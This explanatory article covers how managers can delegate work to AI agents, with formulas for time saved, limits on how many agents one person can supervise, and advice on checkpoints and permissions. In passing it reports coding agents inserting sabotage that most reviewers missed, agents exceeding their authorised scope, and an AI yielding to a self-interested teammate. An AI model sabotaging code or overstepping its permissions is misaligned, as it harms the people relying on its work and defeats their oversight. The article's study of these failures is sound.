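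The researchers profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. Their average level was 5.6 for factual memory and 4.0 for language, but only 2.0 for planning and 0.3 for object permanence. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable model for all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little between activities. Most activities need much the same core of knowledge, language and planning, so the profiles added little to a single overall score for choosing *between* models.

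They are more useful for choosing tasks. The researchers combined each activity's suitability with how important employees considered it, and found that the best candidates for AI were research, administration and data analysis. At one company with 35 respondents, communication and research looked most promising, while problem solving and computer use were important but less suitable.

The main weakness is that the employees rated how much each ability matters to a task, not how much of it the task requires. With the average levels above, a task with 70% of its weight on factual memory and 30% on object permanence scores 0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.0, the same as a task that needs only language. But if the work depends on keeping track of hidden objects, strong factual memory won't make up for weak object permanence. A user can change the formula to penalise weak abilities more, but has to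 know when to do so.

Most of the test questions were also text, and the researchers tested the models without the harnesses that companies use. A harness that tracks the state of a project could make up for poor object permanence. Newer models have since replaced these six. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide what to try in a pilot, not to predict how often the system will succeed.

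### When delegation saves time

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* proposes deciding whether to delegate a task based on three quantities: the time H a person would need to do it, the probability p that the AI produces an acceptable result, and the time A needed to request, wait for and check that result. A pilot can measure p directly.

As in OpenAI's calculation for GDPval, letting the AI try once and redoing bad work takes A + (1 − p)H on average. Delegating therefore saves time whenever:

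A < pH

If a task would take a person an hour and the AI succeeds 70% of the time, delegating it avoids 42 minutes of work on average (pH). Subtracting 15 minutes of overhead, which includes checking the result, leaves a saving of 27 minutes. Delegating saves time on average at any success rate above 25%, which is the overhead divided by the time the person would need (A/H). If checking alone took half an hour, the success rate would have to be above 50%.

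The essay applies this to GPT-5.2, which matched or beat experts 72% of the time on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. With one hour for checking, the formula gives a saving of about four hours. The essay's figure is three hours, which would be right if writing the prompt and other overhead took another hour. Waiting time should count towards A only if the person can't do something else in the meantime.

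The formula assumes that the person notices every bad result. Suppose the person accepts a wrong result in a share q of all attempts, and each such mistake later costs L.

| Outcome | Probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right | p | A |
| Wrong, and the person notices | 1 − p − q | A + H |
| Wrong, but the person accepts it | q | A + L |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding them up gives A + (1 − p − q)H + qL. Delegation therefore saves time when:

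A + qL < (p + q)H

For the same hour-long task, if q is 10% and L is 300 minutes, the left side is 45 minutes and the right side is 48, so the saving falls from 27 minutes to 3. Delegating would lose time if a missed mistake wasted more than five and a half hours. If five more minutes of checking halved the number of missed mistakes, the saving would rise from 3 minutes to 10.

L is usually the hardest number to estimate. It can range from almost nothing for a clumsy sentence in an internal email to possibly weeks for a wrong figure in a tax return. Some harms, such as an injury, shouldn't be measured in minutes.

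After the AI fails, a second attempt saves time on average under the same condition, A < pH, but p is now the chance of success *given that the first attempt failed*. This leaves missed mistakes aside. If failures were pure bad luck, p would still be 70% and the second attempt would again save 27 minutes on average.

But suppose 60% of the tasks are easy for the AI and always succeed, while the other 40% are hard and succeed a quarter of the time. The overall success rate is still 70%, but a failure now means the task is hard, so the next attempt has only a 25% chance of success and an expected saving of zero. If the AI could never do the hard tasks, every retry would waste 15 minutes. METR's repeated runs suggest that systematic failure of this kind is common. After a failure, it makes more sense to supply missing information, try a different system or do the task oneself than to repeat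 the same request.

### When users can't see the weak spots

A 70% success rate is an average, but the manager needs to know the rate for the task at hand. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) studies this problem in a theoretical paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, which compares an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are questions the system has learned to answer. Between them, it has to guess from the nearest ones, so the longest spans are the riskiest.

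Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Someone who considers any span over 6 metres unsafe would accept the bridge based on the first average and reject it based on the second. In Gans's full model, the pylons stand at random points, and the average span a user experiences is twice the ordinary average. Doubling the number of pylons halves both averages, but users still spend the same share of their time on the longer spans. This may be why surprising failures continue even as models improve.

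The bridge calculation applies only to tests that give too much weight to what the system knows well. A firm that tested the system on a random sample of the firm's work would get the right average. Gans's argument is also mathematical and isn't based on measurements of real users.

The more general point is that an average can hide where the failures are, and the delegation rule shows how expensive this can be. Suppose the hour-long tasks are a mixture of two kinds:

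| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Right (p) | Wrong but accepted (q) | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2/3 | 95% | 0% | 42 minutes |
| Unreliable | 1/3 | 20% | 30% | −75 minutes |

The averages are still 70% and 10%, so a manager who can't tell the tasks apart and delegates them all saves 3 minutes per task. One who can identify the reliable tasks and delegates only those saves 28 minutes per task, averaged over the whole workload. If each missed mistake wasted 400 minutes instead of 300, the first manager should stop using AI altogether, while the second would still save 28 minutes per task.

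A well-calibrated system could help by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, users have to learn from experience where it fails. Gans shows that they learn slowly when tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes sharply between similar tasks, because success at one task is then little evidence of success at the next. People who avoid a system for some kind of work also don't find out whether it has improved.

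### How many agents one person can supervise

Even when delegating one task clearly saves time, the savings don't add up indefinitely, because somebody has to check all the results. If an agent works for a time T between results and each result takes a time C to check, the most agents one person can keep busy is:

(T + C) / C

If each agent works for 45 minutes and its output then takes 15 minutes to check, one supervisor can handle at most four agents. If faster agents did the same work in 15 minutes, the limit would fall to two. Supervisors can therefore handle more agents when the agents do longer tasks or produce work that is quicker to check, but not when the agents just work faster.

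Developers' habits are roughly in this range. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of them most often ran three sessions. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who had given small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers sometimes missed that an agent had stopped to ask a question, or forgot which session was working on what.

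Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps with planning and shows which agents need attention. In a test on short coding tasks, 16 developers completed 63% more tasks in a given time with the tool and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

Supervising AI agents is difficult partly because they write faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. One agent can write six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three agents together can write about 19 to 26 times as fast.

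Supervisors may also believe they have checked enough when they haven't. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, found that participants ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. It also found that their confidence was about the same on every task, although how often they found the defects varied a lot. A manager therefore can't tell how reliably reviewers catch errors by asking how sure they are, and would do better to plant some known errors and count how many they find.

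Long and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Among those who were explicitly warned, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Sabotage is harder to find than an ordinary mistake because it is designed to look harmless, but the warnings should have made up for much of that.

Supervision is also tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to The Decoder, workers who had to oversee AI agents a lot reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People felt most productive using three AI tools at once and less productive using more than four. These are workers' own impressions, and the productivity finding is about tools, which aren't the same as agents.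 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers start approving things by reflex and can eventually lose the skills they need to review the work.

Three or four agents is a reasonable starting point for an experienced developer, but there is no good evidence for a general number. The choice of system also matters, because some systems need more human review than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand tasks.

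### Putting this into practice

The most useful first step for managers is to divide work according to what the AI system does well in their own workplace. In an experiment by Ju and Aral (2025), 2,234 people made advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent. The teams with AI made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams produced better images. The ads made with AI also resembled one another more. A marketing team with the same results might let AI draft the text and ask people for the initial ideas and pictures, though newer image generators could change who should make the pictures. Managers should also reserve some work that AI could do for junior staff, who need the practice to become the experts who later check the AI's work.

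Checkpoints before the end help with longer jobs. Suppose three minutes spent reading the agent's plan would prevent half of the failures in the hour-long example. Leaving missed mistakes aside, p rises from 70% to 85% and A from 15 minutes to 18, so the average saving rises from 27 minutes to 33. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the finished output. Many companies already check earlier. Of the 86 working systems in a study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly delegated fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards.

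Agents can share some of the checking. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes teams of one person and several agents running X-ray experiments. The lead agent introduced 45 to 61% of all errors and caught 41 to 48%, including many of its own. But the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one type of structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. This suggests using agents to look for slips and people to judge whether the work is going in the right direction, though one example can't establish that people are generally better at judging direction.

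Agents also need to be told in writing much of what a colleague would pick up by listening. *Management as AI superpower* notes that good instructions are similar across fields, from a film director's shot list to a Marine's five-paragraph order. They explain the goal and the reason for it, what the worker may decide alone, what counts as finished, which interim results to deliver and what to check before submitting the work. The Google study suggests also telling the agent which documents are current, who makes which decisions and what it must not share.

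An agent's authority should be limited by its software as well as its instructions, since agents exceeded their authorised scope in a number of incidents in 2026. An agent can start with permission to read and draft, then get permission for actions that are easy to undo, while still needing a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to customers. The actions it takes without approval have to be easy to undo in practice. When the Google agent made a series of edits in a shared document, the software gave people no simple way to isolate and reverse its changes. People also need to know what the limits are. The Google agent could send private messages only to people on an approved list, but one user who received them couldn't remember anybody on the team agreeing to it.

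Finally, one named person should direct each agent and answer for its work. One Google user compared the agent to an intern taking orders from nine people. One Useful Thing mentions a test by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere in which an AI often gave in to a teammate who pushed hard for their own interests at the team's expense. A named person can settle conflicting requests, and colleagues know whom to call when the agent appears to be handling a problem but isn't. That person can only answer for the agent's work if they have enough time to check it and can stop the agent.

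### Whether "employee" is a useful comparison

Mollick thinks that working with agents is increasingly like managing people. He asked a class of mostly executive MBA students to create start-ups in four days using AI tools. Few had ever written code, but he estimates that they got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a semester. He attributes part of this to their experience of management and of their own fields, which helped them explain what they wanted and judge the results. The class had no control group, so better AI tools could account for most of the difference. Still, people who know how to write a clear brief and give useful feedback probably have an advantage.

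Some of the Google teams found the comparison helpful too. One treated the agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks inside the team's chat, where mistakes were easy to correct. Several users thought an agent should earn independence this way, as a junior colleague would.

The comparison also encourages people to expect things the system may not deliver. After an engineering lead publicly told the Google agent to stop talking, it messaged the lead to ask for such feedback in private. One colleague concluded, "It has a feeling." Other users never wanted it to act human. Qadri and colleagues argue that calling an agent a teammate makes it unclear who is accountable, but they don't think "tool" is right either, because a tool doesn't start conversations or assign work to people. They suggest treating agents as a new kind of participant in organisations, with its own rules.

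The employee analogy is useful for deciding how to delegate to an AI system but unreliable for judging what the system can do. Managers are most likely to confuse these two uses when deciding how far to trust an agent based on its past work. A junior employee who handles small tasks well is probably ready for somewhat different ones, but an agent's record is good evidence only about tasks like those it has already done. One Google user remarked that the agent was very good at some things and very bad at others, and that "these two extremes don't usually happen in humans". Even 20 successes in a row on one kind of task are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Managers should therefore grant an agent independence separately for each kind of work, based on its record there, and require it to earn at least some of that independence again whenever a new model replaces the old one.
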